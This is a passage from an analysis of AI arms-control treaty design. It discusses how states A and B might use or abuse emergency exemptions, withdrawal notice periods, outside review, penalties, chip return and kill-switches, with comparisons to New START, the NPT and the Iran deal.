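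Under a clause like Article XV, A would then have to give up its chips. Realists would expect A to refuse unless B could threaten something worse. Institutionalists might expect partial compliance, as when Russia kept to the New START ceilings after it stopped inspections. Domestic-politics liberals would expect companies that had paid for the data centres to lobby against closing them. Constructivists would expect A to argue that the duty was unlawful or unfair. They would also expect other governments' reactions to depend on whether those governments had believed A's first claim.

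By this point, the year's notice protects B much less than it seems to. A has already trained the model under the exemption for six months, and its officials can copy the finished model to a few disks. Removing the chips would make the model harder to run at scale, but inspectors could not certify that no copy remained.

B could learn more about A's motives by offering to help repair A's power grid if A ended the programme. A would have a reason to accept if it wanted only protection, but would need a new excuse to continue the programme if it wanted a lead.

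### Designing better clauses

Negotiators could narrow the exception by exempting a fixed amount of compute, such as one declared run of a set size each year, instead of a purpose. Inspectors can count chip-hours far more easily than they can judge intentions. But a narrow exception may not cover an emergency that nobody foresaw, and a state in real danger might then leave the agreement or break the rule, as Ukraine did when it suspended the landmine ban.

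Outside review would help with vague claims, but a reviewer who examined A's cyber tools could learn how to attack A. If the reviewing council needs consensus to reject a claim, A can also veto the rejection of its own claim. Negotiators could reverse the rule, as they did for snapback in the Iran deal, so that an exemption lapses after 30 days unless the council renews it. On a two-member council, B could then block even an honest claim.

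In Rosendorff and Milner's trade model, a penalty for using the exception works because the states that most need relief are also the most willing to accept the penalty. With AI, a penalty may deter the wrong states. Suppose an honest state would lose 4 by complying in an emergency, while a dishonest one would gain 17 from a decisive lead (the difference between 20 and 3 in the earlier game). Any penalty between 4 and 17 would deter the honest state but not the dishonest one. The parties could instead let B train a model of the same size whenever A uses the exception. This would remove much of A's advantage, but it would also produce two of the systems the agreement was meant to prevent.

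Under staged notice, a departing state would face the most urgent duties first. It might have to stop large training runs on the first day, keep inspectors on site throughout, and give up chips only in the later months. A government that had decided to race could still ignore the first stage. A long timetable would also harm members facing a fast-moving outsider, so negotiators might need to allow a shorter one when that threat is independently confirmed.

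The parties could also require a departing state to return the benefits of membership, such as imported chips, much as nuclear exporters may reserve the right to demand equipment back from a state that leaves the NPT. Like a ban on chip sales, this requirement would hurt the United States or China less than a country that depends on foreign chips.

All these remedies need some cooperation from a state that has decided to leave. Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods that the parties would put in place at the start. Each power could hold a switch that permanently shuts off the other's clusters, chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working, or the parties could keep key data centres in third countries. But a government would not sign if it feared that a rival could use the switch in a quarrel over Taiwan or that a hacker might find it.

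The United States and China are more likely to accept an exception defined in numbers, an equal allowance for the other side, and a notice period in which large training runs stop immediately and inspectors stay in place. These terms would not stop a determined government from leaving, but its rival could know within days if it continued large training runs or expelled the inspectors.
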